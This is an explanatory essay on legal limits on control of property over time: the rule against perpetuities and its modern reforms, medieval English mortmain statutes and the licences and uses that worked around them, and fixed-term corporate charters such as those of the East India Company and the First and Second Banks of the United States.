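Anna's will, from the opening example, left the profits of the farm to her son Ben for life and then the land to the first of his children to reach 21. Ben's interest vested when Anna died, so only the grandchild's interest, which vests at 21, needs testing. Ben is the life in being to measure from, because he must be alive, or only recently dead, when any child of his is born. In the worst case, he dies while his partner is pregnant with their only child, who turns 21 a little more than 21 years later. The rule allows for the pregnancy, so the gift is valid. It would have been valid even if Ben had never had a child, because it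 would have failed at his death or soon after.

Now suppose Anna thought 21 was too young to run a farm and wrote 25 instead. Ben had no children when Anna died in 2026. If Clara is born in 2036 and Ben dies in 2038, she will turn 25 in 2061, 23 years after his death and two years too late. Nobody in 2026 can rule this out, so the gift is void from the start, even if Ben lives to see Clara turn 25. Ben keeps his right to the profits. The right to the farm after his death goes to whoever is entitled to the rest of Anna's estate, who may well be Ben himself.

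The result is just as harsh for a gift to a group, which fails entirely if it might vest too late for any one member. If Anna had left the farm to "all Ben's children who reach 25", and Ben already had a daughter of 24, that daughter would lose her share too.

The most notorious example concerns an elderly woman. Suppose Anna also leaves some savings to her sister Ruth, who is 80. Ruth gets the income for life, and then her children get it for their lives. When the last of those children dies, the capital goes to whichever of Ruth's grandchildren are still alive. Ruth has two children, both in their fifties. If she has no more children, the grandchildren's interest will be settled when the second of these two dies, which is well within the period because both were alive in 2026.

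But the law conclusively presumes that Ruth can have another child, as *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) explains. Suppose she gives birth to Max in 2027, she and her two older children die in 2028, and Max lives until 2107. Nobody will know which grandchildren are alive to take the capital until Max dies, long after the 2049 deadline. This possibility makes the gift to the grandchildren void, even though nobody expects Ruth to have another baby. The Harvard professor Barton Leach, who enjoyed making fun of this reasoning, called a woman in Ruth's position "the fertile octogenarian".

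The presumption goes back at least to *Jee v. Audley* (1787), in which the judge voided a gift because an elderly couple might have had more daughters. He knew that this defeated the dead man's wishes, but said he would not "strain to serve an intention" if that meant overturning established rules of law.

Leach also named "the unborn widow". If Anna leaves income to Ben for life, then to his widow for life, and then the capital to whichever of his descendants are alive when the widow dies, the last gift is void. Ben is 30, but late in life he could marry a woman born after Anna died, and she might outlive him by more than 21 years.

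A careful lawyer can avoid all these traps with a few words, so in practice the rule did most harm to families whose lawyers had not mastered it. If Anna had limited the second set of payments to Ruth's children "now living", Max would not have mattered and the capital could have gone to the grandchildren as planned. Naming people can also take a gift outside the rule. vLex's *Rule against Perpetuities* gives the example of a man who leaves property to his son for life and then to the son's children, Ann and Richard. Their interest has already vested, so it cannot vest too late.

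### Why judges chose lives and 21 years

Dukeminier and Krier explain that the period arose because the heads of landed families worried about leaving estates to incompetent sons, and judges thought this a fair concern. A father could judge which of the relatives he knew were reckless or reliable and give instructions accordingly, but he could know nothing about people not yet born. The judges therefore let his decisions govern living members of the family, and later allowed extra time for the next generation to grow up, since somebody had to look after a child's property.

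The Earl of Arundel's settlement fits this account well. He knew Thomas was unlikely to marry, and he planned for Henry and Charles accordingly. The gifts that Nottingham struck down depended on whether a line of descendants the earl would never meet died out.

The fit is weaker elsewhere. After 1833 a settlor could add 21 years even if nobody in the next generation was a child. More importantly, the courts never required the lives in being to be those of the settlor's family or of anyone who benefited from the gift, so drafters could extend the period far beyond what the settlor's knowledge could justify.

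### Royal lives and healthy babies

A will can make a trust last until 21 years after the last survivor of a named group dies, provided everyone in the group is alive when the will takes effect. A court must be able to identify the group's members, so "everyone now living in the world" would not be valid. Within that limit, a settlor who wants the trust to last as long as possible would name as many young people as possible.

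English lawyers often used the descendants of a monarch. A royal family is large, it tends to have good medical care, and newspapers report its births and deaths. A dead monarch usually worked better than a living one, because there were more descendants and one of them was more likely to be a baby. American lawyers have used the Kennedys and the Rockefellers. Companies can use the clause as well as families. In 2023, a development agreement over Disney's land in Florida named the living descendants of King Charles III, in case a court rejected its perpetual term.

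Another method is to pick a dozen healthy newborn babies from different families. If each has a one in ten chance of living to 100, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. If one does, the period will last at least 121 years. If the last survivor reaches 104, it will last 125 years, roughly what the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, thought royal lives could achieve. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, and a baby who matched it would give a period of 143 years.

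Even the lifespans in an ordinary family can let a will delay an inheritance for about 90 years. When the Michigan lumber baron Wellington Burt died in 1919, his will locked up most of his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild who was born in his lifetime. She died in 1989, and his heirs divided an estate of more than $100 million in 2011, 92 years after his death.

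So by the twentieth century the rule was strict in the wrong places. It voided Anna's modest gift to a grandchild who reached 25, while a settlor with a good lawyer could keep ownership unsettled for well over a century by tying the time limit to the lives of newborn babies.

### Waiting to see what happens

By the middle of the twentieth century, the rule covered personal property and interests in trusts as well as land, and nearly every English-speaking country had it (Simes, *Is the Rule Against Perpetuities Doomed?*, 1953). But opinion was turning against it. Leach called the rule the "sanctum sanctorum of the law" in 1951 and a "technicality-ridden legal nightmare" a year later.

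A Pennsylvania statute of 1947 had persuaded Leach. It tests a gift against what does happen, rather than against everything that might happen as the traditional rule does, an approach known as "wait and see". The length of the period stays the same, but a court does not strike out an interest at the start merely because it could vest too late.

Under this approach, Ruth's grandchildren will almost certainly get their money. Ruth will not have a baby at 81, so the last of her children to die will be someone who was alive in 2026, and the capital will vest in time. Clara is less certain to get the farm. If Ben dies after her fourth birthday, she will turn 25 within 21 years of his death and can take it. If he dies in 2038, when she is two, she will miss the deadline by two years and get nothing under the gift.

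Simes objected that nobody could be sure whose lives to count, and that people would have to wait years to learn whether an interest was valid. He also feared that the reform would strengthen the dead hand, and that the rule would eventually cease to exist in anything like its familiar form. Half a century later, Dukeminier and Krier found that the practical problems he worried about had caused little trouble with trusts, but that he had been right about the dead hand.

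Wait and see favours the settlor. Under the old rule, a gift that might vest too late failed at once. Under wait and see, such a gift has a good chance of surviving, and at worst it fails many years later. But the reform seems not to blame for most of what followed, since it gave well-advised settlors no more time than they could already get from royal lives clauses.

### Ninety years, then 125

Waiting still required someone to track the measuring lives, possibly for a century. In the 1980s the American commission that drafts model laws for the states proposed a fixed period instead. Under its *Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities*, a future interest is valid from the start if it satisfies the traditional rule or is certain to vest or fail within 90 years. Otherwise, everyone waits for 90 years, and a court then rewrites any interest still unvested, keeping as close as it can to the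 settlor's plan.

The 90 years would run from Anna's death in 2026 to 2116. Clara turns 25 in 2061, so she gets the farm even if Ben dies when she is two. The drafters chose 90 years because they estimated that wait and see would allow about that long on average. In *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (2014), Waggoner, who led the drafting, calls the old rule deeply flawed.

Dukeminier and Krier thought the change was a mistake, although two dozen states had adopted the act by the time they wrote. The old period was based on the lives of people the settlor might have known. They argued that a bare number like 90 years, which has no such basis, invites people to propose a bigger one. Waggoner answered that most contingencies are resolved long before the period ends, and that the unused time does no harm. That is true of badly drafted gifts that need rescuing, but it is less reassuring about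 settlors who plan from the start to use all 90 years.

The complaint about lost principle has some force, but royal lives clauses had already cut the link between the period and the settlor's knowledge for anyone who consulted a specialist. Measuring the period by lives still gave a reason not to allow a longer one. Several American states later chose periods of centuries or no limit.

England moved in the same direction more slowly. It adopted wait and see in 1964, with a statutory list of the lives that counted. In 1998 the Law Commission recommended a single fixed period of 125 years, because that was probably the longest period anyone could obtain by using royal lives. Parliament enacted the fixed period in 2009 and combined it with wait and see. In effect, this gave every settlor the period that the best-advised ones already had, without the need to keep track of royal descendants.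 The Australian state of Queensland switched to the 125-year period in August 2025.

### What the rule leaves alone

Because the rule is about vesting, it limits the length of a trust only indirectly. Suppose Anna leaves the profits of the farm to Ben for life, then to his children for their lives, and then the farm to her niece Grace, who is alive and has no condition to meet. Grace's interest vests when Anna dies, and if Grace dies before the life interests end, it passes to her heirs. The right of Ben's child Clara to the profits vests by the time Ben dies. All these interests are valid under the traditional rule. If Ben dies in 2038, the perpetuity period ends in 2059, but the trust will continue until 2136 if Clara lives to 100. The trust must eventually end, because somebody will own the farm outright when the last life interest runs out.

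While the trust lasts, the rule does not affect Anna's other instructions. Her order to keep cows tells the trustees how to run the farm and does not make its ownership uncertain, so there is nothing to vest. If the order is foolish, the family needs some other legal remedy.

The rule allows some conditions to last for ever. Suppose Anna, in an American state that follows the traditional rule, gives a field to a neighbour for as long as nobody sells alcohol there. If she adds that the field goes to Ruth if anyone does, Ruth's interest is void, because the first sale might come centuries later. If she leaves out Ruth, the field returns to Anna's heirs after a sale. Their right is valid however late the sale comes, because courts treat it as already vested. A gift that passes from one charity to another is also exempt, even if the triggering event is hundreds of years away.

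The rule also does not limit how long a trustee can serve, because the office of trustee is not a future interest in the farm. David, the trustee, can stay in office for as long as the trust lasts and he is fit to serve. If a trust company replaces him, it may serve until the trust ends. The rule does not limit the life of a corporation either. A monastery or company that owns land outright has a vested interest from the first day, so it can keep that land for a thousand years without breaking the rule.

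## How did mortmain laws restrain institutions that never die?

The rule against perpetuities did not restrict monasteries, but about four centuries before the Duke of Norfolk's Case, English kings had begun to limit what land religious houses could acquire. Their motive was also different, since owners that never died cost the king and his barons money.

### What a lord lost

In feudal theory, all land in England came from the king, and each holder owed services to the lord above him. Suppose Hugh, a baron, grants a farm to Roger in return for military service. Hugh also profits from events in Roger's family. If Roger dies when his son is ten, Hugh takes the farm's income until the boy is 21, or £110 if the farm brings in £10 a year. If the heir is an unmarried girl, Hugh can sell the right to marry her. If Roger dies without an heir, the farm returns to Hugh, a right called escheat. If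 Roger commits treason, the king takes the farm.

Now suppose Roger gives the farm to a priory. The priory will never die, be a child, marry or commit treason, so Hugh and the king lose these chances for good. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Mortmain* quotes a Norman phrase for the tenant a lord wanted, *homme vivant, mourant et confiscant*, a man who lives, dies and can forfeit his land. In France, religious houses at first supplied a knight for the military service they owed. French lords could also make a house name a living man as its nominal tenant and collect their dues when he died.

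The eighteenth-century lawyer Daines Barrington, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, thought that English kings and barons before Henry VIII objected to land that never changed hands because they lost income from it, not because they saw any public harm in it. The early mortmain laws were therefore not a protest against control by the dead, although later lawyers used them as one.

### From Magna Carta to 1279

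In the late twelfth century, tenants increasingly gave land away as if they owned it outright. In *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents*, Raban (1982) finds the first signs of lay agitation about mortmain in these years. Some lords wrote restrictions into their grants.

The 1217 reissue of Magna Carta targeted a sham used to avoid feudal dues. Some religious houses had royal charters that freed all their land from these dues, including any they acquired later. A tenant could give his farm to such a house, take it straight back as the house's tenant, and claim the exemption. The reissue cancelled these gifts and gave the land to the lord, but it did not stop a house from acquiring land that it meant to keep.

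The barons won a broader rule in 1259, when the Provisions of Westminster barred religious houses from acquiring land without the consent of the lord from whom the tenant held it. But Henry III favoured the clergy, and the Statute of Marlborough, which re-enacted most of the Provisions in 1267, omitted this rule. His son Edward I revived the policy in November 1279 with the Statute of Mortmain.

### Who could take the land

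The statute's wording is very broad. Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* translates it as forbidding any person, "religious or other", to buy, sell or receive land by gift, lease or any other title, or to obtain it by "craft or wile", if that would bring the land into mortmain. The penalty was forfeiture, and the statute set out who could claim the forfeited land.

Suppose Roger gave his farm to the priory on 1 March 1280. Hugh, the immediate lord, had until 1 March 1281 to enter the farm and keep it for himself and his heirs. If he did nothing, the lord above him had the next six months to do the same, and so on up the chain. If every lord who was an adult, in the country and out of prison failed to act for a year, the king would take the farm and had to grant it to new tenants in return for services towards the defence of the kingdom. The lords kept their rights of wardship and escheat.

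Raban points out in *Enforcement of the Statute* (1982) that these instructions are not quite consistent. The second lord's six months began on 1 March 1281, but the king could apparently take the farm from the same day. Raban found little evidence of how anyone resolved the conflict.

The incentives were better designed than the timetable. Hugh did not need to care about the defence of the realm, since he would gain a farm by enforcing the law. If he was too pious to act, or the priory had paid him not to, the next lord up had the same incentive. To be safe, a priory had to satisfy everyone up to the king. The king's reward was smaller, because he could not keep the land. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, this was because the Crown never dies either, so land that stayed in the king's hands would still have been in mortmain.

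Some lords did act. In Edward I's reign, William Tochet discovered that his tenants at Appleby, in what is now North Lincolnshire, had used a lease to disguise a permanent transfer of their holding to Thornholme Priory, so he entered the property and took possession.

Enforcement depended on somebody doing what Tochet did, because a forbidden gift was not void. The priory became the owner and could keep the farm until a lord or the king took it.

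### Licences

The statute made no provision for exceptions, but in 1280 the king granted a licence to break it, and many more followed. A typical licence allowed a named person to give a particular piece of land to a particular religious house. The permission did not expire. One of Edward's licences let a prior and convent and their successors hold the land in perpetuity, as long as the lords still received their customary services.

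By the early fourteenth century, a religious house could also get a general licence to acquire land up to a fixed annual value from any willing donor or seller. Jones's *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348* (1975) traces several of these licences in the fenland of eastern England. Thorney Abbey received a licence for £20 a year in 1314 and did not use it up until 1392. Crowland Abbey took from 1327 to 1398 to use up one of the same size. Eton College's *Royal Patents* shows that the Crown was still issuing such licences in 1478, when it allowed the college to acquire land worth up to £20.

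A licence could set a deadline for acquiring property, even though the institution could then keep the property indefinitely. Between the 1390s and about 1420, St Oswald's, a small priory in Gloucester, paid for three successive licences to take over the income of the parish church at Minsterworth. The third required the priory to act within a year, according to Nichols's *The Augustinian Canons in the Diocese of Worcester* (2009).

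The legal historian T. F. T. Plucknett thought that property kept flowing to the Church much as before, while the king took "such toll as he could get" from every gift. Raban quotes this view in the *Introduction* (1982) to her book, but her research supports only part of it. She found that licences were not originally meant to raise money, though kings increasingly exploited them for it. The Crown issued few licences in the first twenty years, which is hard to explain if Edward wanted to sell as many as possible, although the Church may also have been holding back in the hope that he would soften the law. The Crown charged heavily in times of crisis, such as the last years of Edward's reign and 1311–12. French kings had been selling similar licences since the twelfth century, sometimes for a third of the property's value.

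Once the king charged for permission, he had a reason to let gifts continue, even though he was the only person who could enforce the law when every lord had failed to.

### How much land was the Church still gaining?

Licence counts are an imperfect measure of the statute's effect. Raban warns in *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982) that no two scholars would count licences in quite the same way, although they should agree on the broad trends. A bigger difficulty is that the Church might have gained less land after 1279 even without the statute. Raban doubts that it was still acquiring land on a threatening scale by then. Donors' tastes were also changing, and the economy was getting worse.

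St Augustine's Abbey in Bristol shows why a small number of licences is weak evidence that the statute worked. The abbey received only ten licences to acquire property in the century and a quarter after the statute, the first in 1311. But Nichols found that it already had all its major churches by 1184, almost a century before the statute. The law can hardly have stopped acquisitions that had already ended.

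St Oswald's, by contrast, was the most active of the smaller Augustinian houses that Nichols studied. It received a dozen licences to acquire property after 1279, many for houses and plots around Gloucester. The Astons, a local family, gave the most. A tax survey of 1291 put the priory's whole income at about £25 a year, so a £20 licence could be generous.

Licences do not record the land that religious houses acquired without permission. Both Raban and Jones recognise that such acquisitions were easier when they were small plots on a house's own manors. There the house was itself the immediate lord, so it held the first right to enforce the law it was breaking. Raban thought these gains too small to distort the picture given by the licences. Jones disagreed, having found scores of evasions at Thorney between 1279 and 1348, which made up a sizeable minority of the land it gained. In 1312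 the Crown let houses count illegal acquisitions against their general licences, so a licence could also protect a house if its illegal acquisitions were discovered.

Jones's evidence is detailed but comes from three neighbouring houses, and only Thorney evaded the law on this scale. In her *Conclusion* (1982), Raban accepts that historians have looked for evasion at only a few houses and that how thoroughly officials enforced the law remains unclear. The safest reading is that the statute made acquisition slower and more expensive for houses that still wanted land, and that much of the remaining restraint came from donors losing interest.

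### Land held for a monastery's use

The cleverer religious houses found more or less legal ways around the statute, so they had less need to hide what they did. Raban argues in *Manipulation of the Statute* (1982) that these tactics threatened the law more than outright evasion, which the Crown could at least punish. A house might take a long lease, or have someone buy land and hold it until a licence came through. Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century judge, remarked that religious bodies always employed "the best learned men that they could get". The City of London claimed that the statute did not apply to it, and fought a long dispute with the Crown over this.

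Their most important device was the use, the forerunner of the modern trust. A group of friends would buy a field and hold it "to the use of" a monastery. The monks took the crops, but the friends were the legal owners. Since the friends were all mortal, no undying institution had legally acquired the land.

Lay landholders wanted this arrangement as well as monks. DeVine, in *The Ecclesiastical Contributions to the Development and Enforcement of the English Feoffment*, traces uses to landholders' wish to escape feudal burdens, including the rule that nobody could leave land by will. In a lawsuit of 1371, a lord claimed guardianship of a dead tenant's young son, along with the tenant's manor. The tenant had transferred the manor to friends during his lifetime, and the lord alleged that they had secretly agreed to hand it to the boy when he came of age. The same arrangement could therefore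 deprive a lord of his dues whether the land went to a monastery or a child.

Parliament responded in 1391 with a statute, part of which appears in the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*. Anyone holding land to the use of a religious house had until Michaelmas to get a licence from the king and the lords or sell the land for some other use. Land neither licensed nor sold by then was forfeit, as was any land later bought to the use of a religious house. The statute also stopped clergy from taking over fields next to their churches, consecrating them as graveyards with the pope's authority, and burying parishioners there, as some had been doing.

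The 1391 statute extended the ban to guilds and to towns with a "perpetual commonalty". It was the first law to clearly treat mortmain as a problem with institutions that never die in general. Some guilds had already been asking for permission. Wood-Legh (1934), in *Appendix*, counted seventeen licences for them under Edward III, nearly all to support chaplains. The extension was slightly awkward for the towns, because townspeople had their own long-running quarrels with the clergy. *Mortmain in Medieval Boroughs* suggests that these local conflicts somewhat influenced national legislation.

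Uses survived after Parliament closed one loophole. In the early sixteenth century, six men held a house and fifty acres at Benenden in Kent to the use of the prior of Leeds, according to *The Grebills of Benenden*. Unless the prior had a licence, this arrangement broke a ban that Parliament had passed more than a century earlier. The king's own chancellors also protected uses that benefited charities. Mortmain law thus encouraged the growth of the trust, which later gave families a way to control property for generations.

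### Twenty years of prayers

In 1531, Henry VIII's Parliament made all future gifts of land to fund prayers or masses for the dead void beyond twenty years. People had often left land to pay for a priest to pray for their souls for ever, or for a yearly memorial mass, though some donors specified sixty or eighty years. Many of these gifts went to parish churches and informal brotherhoods, which the older rules did not cover because they were not corporations.

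This law came closer than any other English mortmain law to limiting how long an endowment could last. But it applied only to certain purposes. Coke explained that it targeted "superstitious" uses, such as prayers for souls in purgatory, and that Parliament had not meant to interfere with gifts for education or the poor, so a school could still hold its land for ever.

What counted as superstitious depended on who was in power. English courts later struck down a yearly payment for training Scots to spread Church of England doctrine in Scotland, because Parliament had by then recognised Presbyterian church government there. Under the Catholic Queen Mary, Parliament suspended the mortmain statutes for twenty years from 1554 so that people could give land to the Church again.

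### Seizing what the Church already had

The 1279 statute applied only to new acquisitions. A religious house that already held a field, or acquired one later with a licence, could keep it indefinitely, whether or not it still did anything useful with the income. The law slowed the growth of the Church's estates but could not shrink them, so rulers who wanted the land had to confiscate it.

Henry VIII did so within a few years of the twenty-year rule. His officials surveyed the income of every religious house in 1535, and Parliament dissolved the smaller monasteries the following year. The larger ones had closed by 1540, including St Augustine's in Bristol, which had an income of about £679 a year. A statute of 1545 put the endowments of chantries, where priests said masses for the dead, at the king's disposal, citing the cost of his wars with France and Scotland. Francis Bacon later wrote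 approvingly that land which had been in mortmain "began to stir abroad".

France's National Assembly similarly put all Church property at the disposal of the nation on 2 November 1789, when the state was close to bankruptcy. In return, it promised to pay the clergy and look after the poor. The government then sold the land to back a new paper currency.

Mexico began with a milder measure, the Lerdo Law of June 1856, which ordered the Church and other corporations to sell most of their land. Existing tenants got the first chance to buy. The price was the sum on which the current rent would be 6 per cent interest, so a farm rented for 60 pesos a year cost 1,000. The Church lost the land but was supposed to keep its value. The law also barred corporations from acquiring more land, as mortmain statutes did. It unintentionally harmed Indian villages too, because those that owned land in common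 counted as corporations. In 1859, during a civil war in which the clergy backed the other side, Benito Juárez's government nationalised the Church's property without compensation.

Confiscation worked far faster than licensing, and lawyers could not avoid it through a use. But when governments confiscated property depended more on their need for money than on whether an institution had outlived its purpose, and they could take useful hospitals and schools as well as idle monasteries. Mortmain law was much weaker, but it gave institutions a rule they could plan around.

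### Deathbed gifts, and the end of the statutes

Parliament legislated again in 1736, this time because it worried that dying landowners were giving their estates to charity and leaving their families with nothing. Under the new Act, a gift of land to charity was void unless the donor completed certain formalities and then lived for at least twelve months. A hospital that was given a farm could keep it for ever if the donor lived that long, but if he died after eleven months, his heir took it. Because a will takes effect only at death, the Act effectively stopped people from leaving land to charity by will.

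People called this a mortmain act, but one judge complained that the name was "very improper", since the Act did not aim to keep land away from owners that never die. As with the 1279 statute, the person best placed to enforce it stood to gain the land. Because the gift was void, the heir did not have to wait for a lord to act or race anyone to take possession.

The Mortmain and Charitable Uses Act 1888 replaced the statutes of 1279 and 1391 and nearly all of the 1736 Act. Corporations still needed the Crown's licence to buy land, unless another statute gave them permission. But by the early twentieth century, people could leave land to charity by will with almost no restriction. Parliament repealed the 1888 Act in 1960.

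For nearly seven centuries, the basic English rule barred institutions from acquiring land without permission. Neither the rule nor most of the permissions had an expiry date. The American states mostly did without the rule. James Kent, the New York judge and author of *Commentaries on American Law*, wrote that they had not re-enacted the mortmain statutes, although Pennsylvania had kept parts of them. He thought that, apart from the law of wills, the only legal check on how much land a corporation could acquire was whatever the legislature had written into its charter.

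## Why were corporations once chartered for a fixed term?

A charter could also limit how long a corporation lasted. Early American legislatures often set a term of 20 years, after which the corporation had to close unless the legislature extended the term.

Suppose a legislature in 1800 charters a company to build a toll bridge. The charter lets the shareholders own the bridge as one body and collect tolls, and it may include a promise that nobody else will build within a mile. The public gets a bridge without paying to build it. Nobody knows how busy the road will become. If the charter expires in 1820 and the company is earning 30 per cent a year, the legislature can demand lower tolls in return for another term, which the company could refuse if its charter were perpetual.

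*Rise of the Corporation Nation* (Wright 2009) lists fixed terms and the power to amend charters first among the rules that legislators adopted mainly to protect the public from rapacious companies. Many Americans associated corporations with aristocracy and expected them to be permanent, because they had not yet seen how quickly shares could change hands. Tennessee's constitution declared that "perpetuities and monopolies are contrary to the genius of a free state".

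A fixed term also puts the burden of winning a vote on the corporation's supporters, an advantage Jefferson saw in laws that expire. Two national banks later lost their federal charters when their supporters could not get them renewed.

### The East India Company

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company's first charter on 31 December 1600. The Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants received the sole English right to trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. Anyone who sailed there without the Company's licence would lose their ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the Company. According to the summary in British History Online's *East Indies*, the privilege ran for 15 years. It could end sooner, on two years' notice, if it did not appear profitable to the Crown and the realm. Otherwise, the Queen promised a new charter for another 15 years.

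James I replaced this arrangement in 1609, well before the term was up. The new charter was perpetual, so the Company no longer had to ask for more time, but the Crown could end the charter on three years' notice if it could show that the Company was harming the nation.

Kings still had chances to reopen the terms, because the Company kept asking for new powers. In 1661 Charles II let it judge civil and criminal cases and make war on non-Christian peoples. He granted it Bombay in 1669 for a rent of £10 a year, and later allowed it to coin money there and raise troops. An institution that wants something from the state has to return to it whether or not its charter expires, but the Company returned to ask for further powers and generally received them.

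After the revolution of 1688, rival merchants petitioned Parliament for a share of the trade, and the House of Commons asked William III to give the three years' notice. During the dispute, the Company accidentally missed a tax payment and forfeited its charter. Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the Company, bribed lavishly to get a new one in 1693, with conditions attached. *The Government of India*, a digest of Indian statute law, records that the joint stock was to last only 21 years. Under a further charter of 1694, no governor could stay in office for more than two years.

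Parliament then took over the bargaining and granted trading rights in return for loans. In 1698 it authorised a rival company in return for a £2 million loan to the government, and the two companies later merged. In 1744 the merged Company lent another £1 million at 3 per cent in return for 14 more years of exclusive trade. From 1793 Parliament renewed the charter every 20 years and used the renewals to take away the Company's trade.

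| Year | New term | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | 20 years | The Company kept its monopoly but had to carry some goods for private traders |
| 1813 | 20 years | Other British merchants could trade with India, but not with China or in tea |
| 1833 | 20 years | The Company gave up trade altogether and became purely a government |
| 1853 | No fixed term | The Company would govern until Parliament decided otherwise |

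Parliament also reformed the Company's government between renewals, in 1773 and 1784, so it did not need a deadline to act. But an expiry date forced ministers to review the Company even when there was no scandal or crisis. After 1853 there was no such date, and it took the Indian rebellion of 1857 to end the Company's rule.

The people the Company governed had no part in these negotiations. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10½ per cent, or £630,000 a year, and charged it to the revenues of India. Indian taxpayers therefore compensated the owners of a monopoly that British merchants had wanted to abolish.

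### The First Bank loses by one vote

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, proposed a national bank in December 1790. Madison objected that a 20-year charter was too long for an untried bank in so young a country, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *The First Bank of the United States*. Earlier in 1790, he had told Jefferson that 19 years might be too short a time to repay a war debt. The House passed the bill by 39 to 20 on 8 February 1791, and President Washington signed it on 25 February.

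The Bank held the government's deposits, paid its bills and lent to private customers. It could also discipline the state banks by refusing to accept their banknotes when they had issued too many. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the state banks resented this and lobbied Congress against renewing the Bank's charter.

The shareholders applied for renewal in 1808, three years before the charter expired, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended it the following year. Congress debated renewal through 1810 without settling it. There was talk of paying the Treasury for a new charter. Eighty petitioners complained that a payment of $1.25 million would be compensation for "the ruin of your constituents", in a protest included among the congressional papers in *Bank of the United States*.

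In January 1811 the House voted 65 to 64 to postpone the renewal bill indefinitely. The Senate tied 17 to 17 in February, and Vice President George Clinton cast the deciding vote against the Bank, which closed on 3 March.

If the charter had been perpetual, the Bank's opponents would have had to pass a repeal through both houses and get it past the president. On the 1811 votes they had just enough support in Congress, but one changed vote in either chamber would have stopped them. Because the charter was expiring, the Bank would close if either house rejected renewal. Congress had also picked the expiry date twenty years earlier, without knowing what conditions the country would face. Fifteen months after the charter expired, the United States was at war with Britain and had no national bank to lend to the government or restrain the state banks. In 1814 most banks outside New England stopped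 exchanging their notes for gold and silver. Madison, by then president, signed a charter for a second Bank in 1816, again for 20 years.

### The Second Bank campaigns for its life

The Second Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal of its charter in January 1832, four years early. President Andrew Jackson, a critic of the Bank, was seeking re-election that autumn. His opponent, Henry Clay, encouraged the application, expecting a veto to cost Jackson votes. The Senate passed a 15-year renewal by 28 to 20 on 11 June, and the House agreed by 107 to 85 on 3 July. Jackson vetoed the bill on 10 July. The Senate's vote to override him three days later, 22 to 19, fell short of the required two-thirds.

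Jackson argued that the Bank was unconstitutional and that it enriched wealthy and foreign shareholders. He also objected that, under the bill, the Bank would pay only $3 million, spread over fifteen years, for a monopoly he valued at $17 million. If the country had to have such a bank, he argued, the government should sell the shares on the open market and keep the profit for the public. The request for renewal gave him an occasion to ask what the privilege was worth, and providing such occasions is much of the purpose of a fixed term.

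The Bank spent heavily on its defence. It paid for pamphlets and reprinted speeches, lent money to newspaper editors and congressmen, and kept Senator Daniel Webster on retainer as its lawyer while he spoke for it in the Senate. Biddle thought Jackson's veto message so wild that he had 30,000 copies distributed, but Jackson won the election easily. In 1833 Jackson stopped depositing federal money in the Bank. Biddle responded by calling in more loans than the Bank's safety required, and wrote privately that only evidence of suffering would move Congress.

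The federal charter expired in March 1836. By then Biddle had obtained a state charter from Pennsylvania, so the Bank lost its national role but stayed in business until it failed in 1841.

This episode shows a drawback of fixed terms, because a rich institution has most reason to spend money on politics when its survival is at stake. But a perpetual charter would not have made the Bank's influence harmless. The Bank would only have had to block a repeal, and in 1832 majorities in both houses supported it. Because the charter was due to expire, Jackson could end it without the agreement of Congress. Whether that was good depends on what one thinks of Jackson's judgement, since he overrode the elected majority to do it.

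### Twenty years for anyone who filed

Each national bank needed its own act of Congress, and most early businesses that wanted to incorporate needed a special act from a state legislature. States had granted some 20,000 charters this way by 1860. Wright notes that many petitioners got theirs quickly and cheaply, while others paid for lobbyists and bribes. States gradually replaced this system with general incorporation laws, which let any group that met certain conditions form a corporation by filing a certificate.

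Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, searched state records for laws of this kind covering manufacturers. New York passed the first in 1811. It applied only to listed industries and limited each company to $100,000 in capital and a life of 20 years. The law itself was temporary until the legislature made it permanent in 1821. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois copied it and later repealed their versions. Connecticut's 1837 law was the first that neither listed the permitted industries nor limited a company's life.

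Most states did not follow Connecticut on this point. Iowa's 1847 law, the most permissive Hilt found, let even one person form a corporation and run it however they pleased, but it still limited the corporation's term to 20 years.

By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organised territories had a general incorporation law. According to the regional figures in Hilt's chapter, 20 of these laws, or 74 per cent, limited a corporation's life. They were all four laws in the mid-Atlantic states, ten of eleven in the Midwest and West, and six of nine in the South. None of the three laws in New England set a limit. The chapter's text gives the overall share as 24 per cent, but this is probably a misprint. The average limit was 39.5 years, almost twice New York's original term.

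Hilt describes these limits, along with caps on capital and rules that some directors must live in the state, as ways to give the state leverage over companies. But a fixed term gave the state less leverage under a general law than under a special charter. When the East India Company's term ran out, Parliament could examine the company and set conditions to suit it. Under a general law, owners whose 20 years had ended could file a new certificate and transfer the business to a new corporation. They would have to accept whatever the law then required of every corporation, but nobody would review whether their company deserved to continue.

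### The Dartmouth College ruling

Fixed terms became more valuable to legislatures in 1819, when the US Supreme Court decided *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. George III had granted the New Hampshire college a perpetual charter in 1769. In 1816 the state legislature tried to take control by adding new trustees and creating a board of overseers. The old trustees sued, and the Court ruled for them because the charter was a contract and the Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

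A legislature therefore could not rewrite a charter without the corporation's consent. It could wait for a 20-year charter to expire, but the original bargain in a perpetual charter might bind the state for ever, however much the college or company had changed.

Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result but pointed out that a legislature granting a charter could reserve the power to change it later. Some states had already done this, and the practice now became common. In the late 1820s New York made all future charters subject to alteration and repeal. Delaware's constitution of 1831 required the legislature to keep the power to revoke each new charter. It also barred any charter from lasting more than 20 years without a fresh vote, unless the charter was for a public improvement.

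Unlike a deadline, a reserved power lets the legislature act as soon as a problem appears, and a useful company does not have to win renewal every 20 years. But somebody must care enough about the problem to get a law passed, so Jefferson's objection to relying on repeal still applies.

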